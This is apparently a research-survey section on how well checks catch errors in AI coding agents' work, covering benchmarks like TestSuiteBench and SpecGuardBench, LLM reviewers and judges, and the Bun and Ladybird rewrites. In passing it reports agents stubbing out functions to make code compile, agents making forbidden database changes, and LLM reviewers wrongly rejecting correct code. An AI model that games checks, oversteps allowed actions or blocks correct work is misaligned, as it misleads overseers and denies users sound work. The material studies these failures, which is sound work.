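### Testing a whole application

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) applies this method to 165 open-source command-line applications. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a detailed specification for each application from its existing tests, and agents then revised it until it caused few failures in newly written tests. The median specification has about 5,600 words. Each application has 74 mutants on average, and 73 percent of the mutants fail exactly one of the reference tests. The evaluated agents received only the specification and had up to six hours to write a test suite. In a separate task, they wrote the application itself.

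| Model | Mutants detected | Valid tests | Reference tests passed by the model's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify. Saying that agents can build the software gives them too much credit, since a program that passes 92 percent of its tests still fails 54 of them if it has the median number, 679. The first and last columns are also hard to compare. The mutants are difficult by design, because usually only one test in hundreds detects them. The mutant score is therefore better evidence of how much of the specification the tests cover than of how many ordinary bugs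 the agent would catch. An agent that scores 55 percent would not necessarily miss 45 percent of ordinary bugs.

Sol's suites were about a fifth the size of the reference suites. A random fifth of the reference tests would detect only about a fifth of the mutants that fail only one reference test, so Sol's low figure of 38 percent is unsurprising for so few tests. But Opus 5's suites were only 9 percent smaller than the reference suites, so most of its misses must come from what its tests check.

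Agents often tested a feature without the combination of inputs that would expose the error. The search command of one application, ast-grep, accepts several files, but one mutant ignored the second. Opus 5 tested the command with two files and detected the error, while Sol used only one file. Other tests used the right input but barely checked the result. For example, one mutant produced a script for the wrong command-line shell. Opus 5's test requested the right script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned some commands, so the mutant passed.

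Uncertainty about the specification explains little of Sol's failure to detect mutants. When Sol could also run the correct program, the share of its tests that were valid rose from 94.4 to 98.4 percent, but it detected only 38.1 percent of the mutants. More reasoning helped much more, raising Sol's score from 31.3 percent at the low setting to 46.5 percent at the highest tested, at about five times the cost.

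On 30 applications, Sol detected 25.5 percent of mutants when it used the detailed specifications and 4.0 percent when it used the developers' own documentation. Part of this drop occurred because the documentation leaves out much of the behaviour that the mutants change.

### Tests that demand too much

TestSuiteBench removes invalid tests before it calculates the mutation score, so it does not penalize agents for tests that reject correct programs. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts such false alarms as failures. Each of its 291 tasks uses one requirement from a feature in one of 13 Python repositories. The agent also sees the code but isn't told that it is correct. The agent has to write a validation harness, which includes a program that generates inputs and a set of checks that can evaluate the result for any input.

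One requirement, from the astronomy library astropy, is that a function must raise a TypeError if its input is not None, a string or a Cosmology object. Sol's harness tried various other inputs and checked for that error. It also tried None and strings, but accepted any result for them because the requirement does not specify one. The harness detected a faulty version of the function that accepted numbers. The library's own tests had missed this fault.

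Zhong and colleagues call a harness faithful if it rejects a version that violates the requirement and accepts every version that satisfies it.

| Model | Violations detected | False alarms | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |

Faithfulness is 11 to 22 points lower than detection because some of the harnesses that detected the violation also rejected an acceptable version. A harness that rejected everything would detect every violation but produce no faithful results.

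A false alarm is also a failure to apply the specification, because the check enforces a requirement that isn't in it. In the online shop, a check that requires exactly three payment attempts during an outage would reject a program that stops after two, even though two is within the limit. The agent might then change correct code to pass its own check.

However, many of the false alarms in SpecGuardBench would do no harm in practice. The programs a check should accept include some that satisfy the requirement it tests but violate another requirement of the same feature. A check that rejects such a program has gone beyond its own requirement, but it has also found a real bug. On a subset of 100 tasks, the agents rejected the fully correct program in 0 to 15 percent of cases, compared with 12 to 23 percent for false alarms of both kinds.

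Cuadron and Gupta found a more serious problem with complete test suites. The correct human-written program passed only 30 to 56 percent of the suites that four models wrote from a specification alone. This is compatible with the high validity in TestSuiteBench, which counts each test separately. If 96 percent of tests are valid, a suite of 18 independent tests will contain at least one invalid test more often than not. GPT-5.6's suites failed the correct program 70 percent of the time and wrong programs 51 percent of the time, so a failing suite was little evidence of a bug. The 51 percent figure comes from only ten repositories and is very uncertain.

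Better inputs would not have fixed most of the failures in SpecGuardBench. When Zhong and colleagues supplied inputs known to expose the violations, Opus 5's and DeepSeek's checks still missed about three quarters of the violations they had missed before. But for Sol, the new inputs fixed about two thirds of the misses. Missing inputs mattered more in TestSuiteBench, which is consistent with these results because agents in SpecGuardBench receive one requirement at a time and so cannot forget any of the few hundred others.

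### When the code and the tests share a mistake

Suppose an agent has to cancel the shop's unpaid orders after two days and overlooks the definition of a day as a working day. It writes this function:

```python
def should_cancel(placed, now):
    return now - placed >= timedelta(days=2)
```

It then writes a test for an order placed at noon on a Friday:

```python
def test_friday_order():
    friday = datetime(2026, 10, 2, 12)
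    assert not should_cancel(friday, friday + timedelta(hours=47))
    assert should_cancel(friday, friday + timedelta(hours=48))
```

The program cancels the order at noon on Sunday, but the specification gives the customer until noon on Tuesday. The test looks thorough because it checks both sides of the deadline, but it passes because it uses the same wrong deadline as the program. If another programmer corrects the function, the test will fail, and an agent that trusts the test may restore the error.

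Mutation testing would not reveal the problem if the agent planted the errors in its own program. The test detects mutants that wait one day or three days, and one that replaces "at least two days" with "more than two days". The suite has a perfect mutation score on these three but is still wrong. The score is informative about the specification only if the mutants come from a program that follows it, as in TestSuiteBench.

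*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) explains that if a builder misreads a specification and both its code and its tests follow that misreading, the code will pass the tests even where it departs from the specification. In most of the failures that *TDD-Agent* (2026) examined, the code passed the agent's own tests but failed the repository's hidden tests. Some of these agents may have understood the task but tested too little, so the result does not show how often the code and tests shared a misreading.

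Seeing faulty code also makes tests worse. In *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), tests that models wrote after faulty code detected 14 percent of the faults, significantly fewer than tests written independently. When Zhong and colleagues showed agents the faulty version of a program instead of the correct one, the share of faithful harnesses fell by 19 to 31 percentage points, even though the agents had instructions to follow the specification and not the code.

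The agents responded differently when their own checks rejected the faulty code. Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 usually treated the checks as wrong, and Opus 5's detection rate fell from 66 to 33 percent. Sol and DeepSeek treated the code as wrong and detected nearly as many violations as before, but their checks also became less accurate. Sol's checks rejected the correct program, which Sol had not seen, in 29 percent of tasks, up from 4 percent.

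### Would another model notice?

A developer can have one agent write the code and another write the tests without seeing it. This catches a mistake in the code only if the second agent does not make the same one. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared programs that 12 models wrote for 224 contest problems. The programs failed the same tests much more often than expected by chance, especially on edge cases such as the largest allowed input. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 percent, which is 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have produced. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24 percent of the improvement expected from independent failures.

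In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people separately wrote the same missile-defence program and made many of the same mistakes. Coding agents wrote 48 programs that passed an initial screening. On a million random inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Some tests are harder than others, which makes programs fail together even if they contain different bugs. The researchers traced the shared failures to their causes.

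Most of the shared failures came from two requirements to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs by several agents.

Ron and colleagues report that majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of this reduction comes from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, single programs average about 173 failures. Voting also lowered the share that failed at least once, from 44 percent of single programs to 32 percent of groups of three. But when two programs in a group had the wrong circle, they outvoted a correct third.

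The same pattern appears when models write tests. In TestSuiteBench, Opus 5's test suites detected 54 percent of the mutants, and adding Sol's and Gemini's suites raised this to only 59 percent. If the three models' misses had been independent, the combined suites would have detected about 82 percent.

Evidence conflicts on whether better models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often on the same wrong answer, but Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' programs failed in more distinctive ways. The two studies measured different things, since programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs. Agreement on a specific wrong answer can be high. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time,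 and a vote among 15 models did worse than the best single model.

### Reviewing code without running it

A model can check code by reading it alongside the requirement and deciding whether they match, instead of writing tests. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a correct and a faulty program for each of more than 700 short tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the five, wrongly rejected 26 percent of the correct programs in one set of exercises and 59 percent in another. It accepted only 2 to 7 percent of the faulty programs in the two sets.

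Asking for more detail usually made the reviewers stricter. On the second set, MBPP, GPT-4o rejected 36 percent of correct programs when it had to answer only yes or no. This rose to 74 percent when it also had to explain its answer, and to 88 percent when it also had to fix any problem it found. Requiring an explanation also lowered the share of faulty programs it accepted from 4 percent to zero. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) also found that more complex prompts led models to reject more correct programs.

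Nearly half of the 4,190 wrongful rejections that Jin and Chen classified were for supposed errors in the program's logic. In 14 percent, the model added a requirement that was not in the specification, and in 12 percent it misread the specification. Some rejections may have been reasonable, because many MBPP descriptions are a single sentence and leave details open. The models are also fairly old. Still, a developer who asks a model to find and fix violations should expect it to report some in correct code.

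### Judging whether an agent followed a policy

When an agent takes actions instead of writing code, a reviewer often has only the transcript. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studies 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. Two people labelled 120 of them, and the paper compares their labels with four automatic evaluators. The first is the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with an answer key. The second and third are GPT-4.1 mini with the written policy and GPT-4.1 mini without it. The fourth is a simple rule that checks whether the agent changed the database when the task called for no change, or left it unchanged when a change was due.

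The four evaluators agreed with the human labels on whether the agent had complied with the policy in 60 to 67 percent of cases, after weighting the sample to represent all the conversations. An evaluator that always answered "compliant" would have agreed in 69 percent. None of the four showed any sign of being better than this baseline, but they were not clearly worse, because the differences are within the margin of error. The human labels are also uncertain. The two people gave the same answer in only 74 percent of cases, even after agreeing on a narrower definition of compliance. They then settled their differences in a meeting.

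The results are clearer for the 11 conversations in which the agent made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking that the policy did not allow it to cancel. Im also tried two larger models as judges.

| Judge | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct conversations failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, no policy | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, no policy | 9 | 4 |
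| GPT-4.1, with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 0 | 40 |

The policy made almost no difference to the weaker judges, which passed nearly everything, but it made Sol much stricter. Without the policy, Sol failed 64 percent of the conversations in which the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data, and 20 percent of the fully correct ones. With the policy, these figures were 96 and 73 percent. The difference between them fell from 44 to 23 points, so Sol became worse at distinguishing the two kinds of conversation.

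The simple rule caught all 11 forbidden changes, which is unsurprising because it looks for changes that the answer key did not expect, and Im counted only those. It caught only 24 of the 53 wrong decisions because it cannot tell whether an expected change had the right content. Sol without the policy caught 34. A transcript can also mislead a judge when the conversation ends politely or the agent claims to have followed the rules.

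Im also had a model check each change before the agent could make it. The check did not significantly reduce the number of forbidden changes, and in the shop it tended to block legitimate ones. In one case, the checking model rejected a valid change to an order five times, mostly because it could not confirm that the order was still pending. The order's status was at character 950 of a database result, but the software had passed on only the first 800.

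## How far to trust a model with code changes

Suppose a coding agent has written the retry loop for the online shop. It sends the programmer the new code and explains that the program attempts a payment at most three times, counting the first attempt. The programmer has to accept or reject the change.

The message is good evidence that the agent found the rule and read it correctly, but much weaker evidence that the code stops after three attempts. In ICLWorld, for example, a right answer about the rule could raise the estimated chance that GPT-6 Astra would complete a computer task from 57.7 to at most 59 percent. A wrong explanation can be more useful, because it gives the programmer a reason to send the change back before reading any code.

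### What maintainers reject

Developers who know a project well reject many patches that pass its tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by coding agents. The patches came from five models and addressed 95 issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They were told to ignore missing tests, which made the agents' patches easier to accept.

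The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68 percent of them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, treats this rate as a measure of how much maintainers' decisions vary, and divides the models' results by it. If maintainers accept patches for 34 percent of a model's issues, the model's adjusted score is 50 percent. The models solved 24 percentage points fewer issues by the maintainers' standard than by the benchmark's tests after this adjustment, and 35 points fewer without it.

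These averages imply that maintainers accepted a little under 40 percent of the agents' patches that passed the tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of such patches even after the adjustment, though the averages imply an adjusted rejection rate between 40 and 45 percent.

The comparison with people puts the agents at some disadvantage. The human patches were finished versions that developers had been able to revise after feedback, while the agents had one attempt. Reviewers may also have recognised some of the human patches, because these were already part of the project. METR makes both points and does not claim that agents cannot write patches that maintainers would accept.

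The reviewers rejected patches mainly because they did not solve the problem, broke other code, or were of poor quality, for instance by ignoring the project's standards. The quality problems fit the results of SWE-Shield, where about half or more of the passing patches violated at least one design constraint. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Claude models, and most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in quality.

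Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, is now a year old, so the acceptance rates are probably out of date. The human patches for these issues were also short, averaging about 17 lines. The large difference between passing the tests and satisfying maintainers is better established. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that Sonnet 4.5 could complete half the time. It was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when it was judged by maintainers.

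### Reviewers can overestimate their own understanding

People don't review every change that agents make. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found that 44.3 percent of 230 agent pull requests merged by established projects in May and early June 2026 had no human reviewer on GitHub. Some of the people who requested those changes may have read the code before submitting it, so the share that nobody read is probably lower.

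Reading the code may not be enough either. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis argues that programmers who write their own changes usually find out when they don't understand the system, because their changes fail. A reviewer given a finished change that passes its tests can approve it without understanding it, and may not realize that they don't understand it.

Spinellis gives several reasons why reviewers might misjudge how far to trust a model's code changes. People tend to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it, an effect psychologists first demonstrated with devices such as sewing machines and can openers. People also check less when an automated system makes a recommendation. And models produce likely-looking code, so their mistakes tend to look plausible too.

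These are reasonable inferences from psychology, but they are not measurements of code review. The closest evidence is the experiment by Onagh and Nayebi, in which participants without a template overestimated their programs' test results by 23 points. The maintainers in METR's study rejected plenty of plausible code, so people who know a project well can often recognize its problems.

Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* describes a case where a good explanation nearly misled an expert. Vendetect, a program that looks for copied code, crashed while a developer was using it. Claude blamed a complicated recursive function (one that calls itself), rewrote it, and submitted the change with a detailed report. The reviewer, who had written the original function, found the explanation plausible. The change stopped the crash, but Vendetect's output was now empty and its unit tests failed.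 The real cause of the crash was two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, which many Macs cannot store in the same folder.

A reviewer can restore some of the missing check by predicting what the code will do before running it. For the payment program, the reviewer could write down how many requests they expect the stand-in payment service to receive if it refuses every one. A wrong prediction shows that either the code or the reviewer's understanding of it is faulty.

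ezyang, in *Read Less, Steer More*, suggests that programmers who want to understand every line should direct the agent closely while it works. They then have less unfamiliar code to read at the end, because they made most of the decisions themselves. This advice comes from coaching junior programmers and not from an experiment. It would probably help most with design decisions. If the programmer has misread the specification, though, close direction puts the same misreading into the code, and somebody else would have to find it.

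### Rewriting Bun

Some very large changes have gone well even though nobody read all the code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The new version became part of the project 11 days after the work began, with Sumner as the only engineer supervising. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an early version of the company's Claude Fable 5.

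Bun's developers wanted to switch to Rust because they kept finding memory errors, such as code that uses memory after releasing it. Rust's compiler catches many of these errors before the program can run.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate each pattern in the Zig code into Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide. He tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. At peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each change, one copy wrote the code and at least two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers worked in separate conversations and did not see the first copy's reasoning.

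The most important preparation was Bun's much older test suite, which was large and written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version as easily as the Zig one. On Linux, the suite ran 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million checks. When the tests first ran on the project's servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 did. According to Sumner, the finished version passed on every platform without anyone skipping or deleting a test. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

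By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, or things that worked before the rewrite and then broke. The developers fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig code checked the result of an operation with `assert`, which performs the operation in every version of the program. The agent's Rust code used `debug_assert!`, which is removed from the released version along with any operation inside it, so the program that users run skipped a necessary step. This resembles the swapped operators in PLSemanticsBench, where familiar-looking code also had a new meaning.

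Another regression came from a placeholder. The Rust code set a block size to 64, with a comment that the real value would come later. In Zig, the block size had been as large as 2,048. The change lowered the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and Bun crashed on some real projects that exceeded the new limit.

Nineteen regressions in half a million lines is about one per 28,000 lines, which is impressive for such a fast rewrite. But the count includes only problems that people had noticed by July. Bun (2026) released the first stable version on 20 August, 98 days after the merge. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had used the Rust version since June.

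The developers also added many features during that time, so the delay does not show how hard it was to make the rewrite reliable. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, written shortly before the release, Piirainen criticises the missed release dates and a backlog of more than 5,000 open pull requests. He also argues that the amount of `unsafe` code, where Rust permits operations that its compiler cannot check, undermines the reason for the rewrite. Sumner says about 4 percent of the code is `unsafe`. The backlog is a good reason to worry about whether reviewers can keep up, but these criticisms do not show that the translation was inaccurate.

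Some outside evidence suggests that the rewrite helped. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, tested both versions for a known memory leak. The Zig version's memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version's stayed near 118 MiB through 4,096. This is a clear improvement, but only on one problem.

### Using another project's tests

The browser project Ladybird translated part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust using Claude Code and Codex. Kling (2026), who led the work, chose what to translate and in what order, and directed the agents with hundreds of small prompts. He then had different models look for mistakes. The work took around two weeks and produced about 25,000 lines of Rust.

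Kling could check the translation with test262, an existing public collection of tests for whether a program follows the JavaScript standard. According to Ladybird (2026), the translation had no regressions on 52,898 of these tests and 12,461 of the project's own.

Kling also required the old and new versions to produce exactly the same bytecode, the instructions that the engine runs. This comparison is stricter than an ordinary test because it can reveal when an instruction differs even if the program's final result is the same. The old version also supplies the correct answer, so no one has to work it out in advance. Willison (2026) argues that a good conformance suite and a trusted version to compare against make this kind of work much safer.

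The same approach works for smaller projects. Willison (2025), in *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2*, took four and a half hours to translate a program that reads web pages, and the new version passed 9,200 existing tests. *Porting an HTML5 Parser to Swift* reports that a later translation of the same program also passed every test in its suite, but crashed on some of a large number of automatically generated inputs.

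In all these projects, the tests existed before the agents wrote any code, so they could not share a mistake an agent made in translation. The agents saw their failures and could correct them. They also had few decisions to make about what the program should do, because the old program already did it. Bun and Ladybird also had an expert in charge. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists three requirements for repeating Bun's success: a motivated engineer who knows the code, an extremely good test suite and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens.

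Most requests are less well specified. If the shop wants a new refund system, it has no old version to check for how to handle gift cards. People are also more likely to write about successful translations than ones they abandoned, so these cases cannot show how often the approach works. Copying an old program also copies its mistakes. The Rust version of Bun inherited a small indexing error from the Zig code, and the lower limit on file names let users trigger it.

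### How good the checks need to be

Suppose agents make 100 changes, 60 right and 40 wrong. The checks reject 55 percent of the wrong changes and none of the right ones, so they reject 22 changes and let through 78. Of those 78, 60 are right, or 77 percent.

These figures are illustrative, though 55 percent is close to the share of TestSuiteBench's deliberately difficult mutants that Claude Opus 5's tests detected. Here is how the result changes with the quality of the checks.

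| Wrong changes rejected | Changes accepted | Wrong changes accepted | Share of accepted changes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 40 | 60% |
| 55% | 78 | 18 | 77% |
| 80% | 68 | 8 | 88% |
| 90% | 64 | 4 | 94% |
| 95% | 62 | 2 | 97% |
| 98.5% | 60.6 | 0.6 | 99% |

If *a* is the share of changes that are right before any checks, and *r* is the share of wrong changes that the checks reject, then the share of accepted changes that are right is

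*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)).

For 95 percent of accepted changes to be right, the checks in this example would have to catch 92 percent of the wrong changes. If the agent got 90 of its 100 changes right, the original checks would be enough. A programmer can therefore improve the result by choosing a better model, giving it easier tasks, or improving the checks.

The checks also need to be better when mistakes cost more. Suppose each correct change earns the shop $1 and each wrong one loses it $99. To break even, the shop would need 99 percent of accepted changes to be correct, and its checks would have to catch 98.5 percent of the wrong ones.

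A second check helps if it catches mistakes the first one misses. If it independently rejected 55 percent of the wrong changes that the first let through, about 8 would remain instead of 18. But in TestSuiteBench, adding two other models' tests to Opus 5's raised detection by only five percentage points, which would remove about two more wrong changes here.

The assumption that the checks never reject a right change is also optimistic. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that tests from pull requests can be too strict because they were written for one particular solution. If the checks in the example rejected 20 percent of the right changes, 48 right changes would get through along with the 18 wrong ones. The share of accepted changes that are right would fall to 73 percent, and the agent might spend time trying to repair the 12 right changes that the checks rejected.

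### Choosing safeguards

Different checks catch different mistakes, so a programmer needs some idea of what is likely to go wrong.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that separate rival readings | Misreading a rule | Somebody has to think of the wrong reading |
| Explicit edge cases | Guessing what the specification leaves open | Time to find and write down the cases |
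| Tests written independently of the code | The same mistake in the code and its tests | A second piece of work, often as demanding as the first |
| Rules enforced by software outside the model | Losing or overriding a rule | Engineering work, and blocked actions that should have gone through |
| Human review of design | Breaking the project's design decisions | Time from people who know the project |

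An input that distinguishes two interpretations of what code should do is often easy to test once somebody has thought of it. Trail of Bits asked three models to translate a one-line C function that adds one to a number, and all three wrote `n + 1` in Python. The C and Python versions agree on every input the C function accepts except the largest. On a typical computer this is 2,147,483,647, one of about 4.3 billion possible inputs, so a thousand random tests would almost certainly miss it. Python returns the next number, but the C standard does not define what happens. Because of this difference, the programmer has to find out what the rest of the program expects before deciding whether the translation is right.

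Spelling out edge cases helps where the agent would otherwise have no instructions. An O'Reilly article describes an app that Claude Code built to show the writer when to leave home to catch a bus. The app predicted the arrival time perfectly, but for a bus going in the opposite direction. The writer had not specified a direction, so a reviewer who looked only at the code would have found nothing wrong.

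The same article recommends writing down what a program must never do. In one case, an AI tool used old user reports to work out how Gson, a library for reading data, should treat repeated names. The tool found that Gson wrongly allowed a repeated name if the first value was empty, and Gson's developers accepted the fix. The author built the tool and is promoting it, so one confirmed bug does not show how well it usually works. Onagh and Nayebi's experiment with templates is better evidence that writing down such rules helps.

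Independent tests have the best record as a check on a model's code changes, because Bun and Ladybird both depended on them. The work of writing these tests is easy to underestimate, since the developers had already done it. A programmer without such a suite can have another model write the tests, though both models may misread the specification in the same way.

Software enforcement works even when an agent ignores its instructions. Some of Bun's tests used enough resources to disrupt the whole machine, and Sumner found that asking the agent to isolate them wasn't enough. He had the operating system limit their memory and processor time. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Rust's compiler is another example, because it rejects many memory errors that a style guide could only warn against.

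**Human review of design** is the hardest to replace, because many design decisions are known only to a project's developers. METR's study is the best evidence that these developers find problems in review that the tests miss. Their judgment also has limits, since they rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. Reviewers could save time by concentrating on decisions that later work will build on, such as whether a change to the shop goes through the payment module, rather than on details like the wording of an error message.

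### Can the agents check themselves?

The Trail of Bits article reports that several people at a 2025 conference in New York said programmers would soon stop reading code altogether. They compared coding agents to compilers, which turn C into machine instructions that most programmers never read. In their view, tests, automated reviewers and repeated attempts will remove the agents' mistakes.

Sumner comes close to this approach, although he read a lot of Bun's code himself. When agents made a mistake, he usually changed the instructions that had produced it and ran the process again. This worked well in several cases. For example, when he asked the agents to make the code compile, some replaced difficult functions with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped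 within a few hours. The reviewing agents also caught memory errors in code that compiled successfully.

Trail of Bits replies that a compiler has to preserve the meaning of a program, and any failure to do so is a bug in the compiler. A model comes with no such guarantee, because it has to interpret the request and may do so differently the next time.

Retrying alone does not solve this. In the example above, suppose the agent retries each rejected change until the checks accept it, and each new attempt has the same 60 percent chance of being right. All 100 changes eventually get through, but the shop now has 23 wrong changes instead of 18, because retrying does not make the checks better at catching mistakes.

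Feedback can improve an agent's later attempts, as it did for Bun, but the agent can also learn to satisfy the check instead of the request. The empty functions compiled, and a person had to notice that they weren't what was intended. The automated reviewers and the test suite also missed all 19 known regressions.

Sumner's approach still seems reasonable for many projects, because users can also find errors after a release. Bun's users reported crashes and broken features, and the developers could fix them quickly. The approach is much riskier when a mistake produces no visible failure or when nobody can undo the damage. The O'Reilly article describes a website that lets any user delete another user's data because nobody wrote down that only administrators may do so. The page would load normally and the tests would pass, and the developers might not learn of the mistake until a customer's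 records had disappeared.
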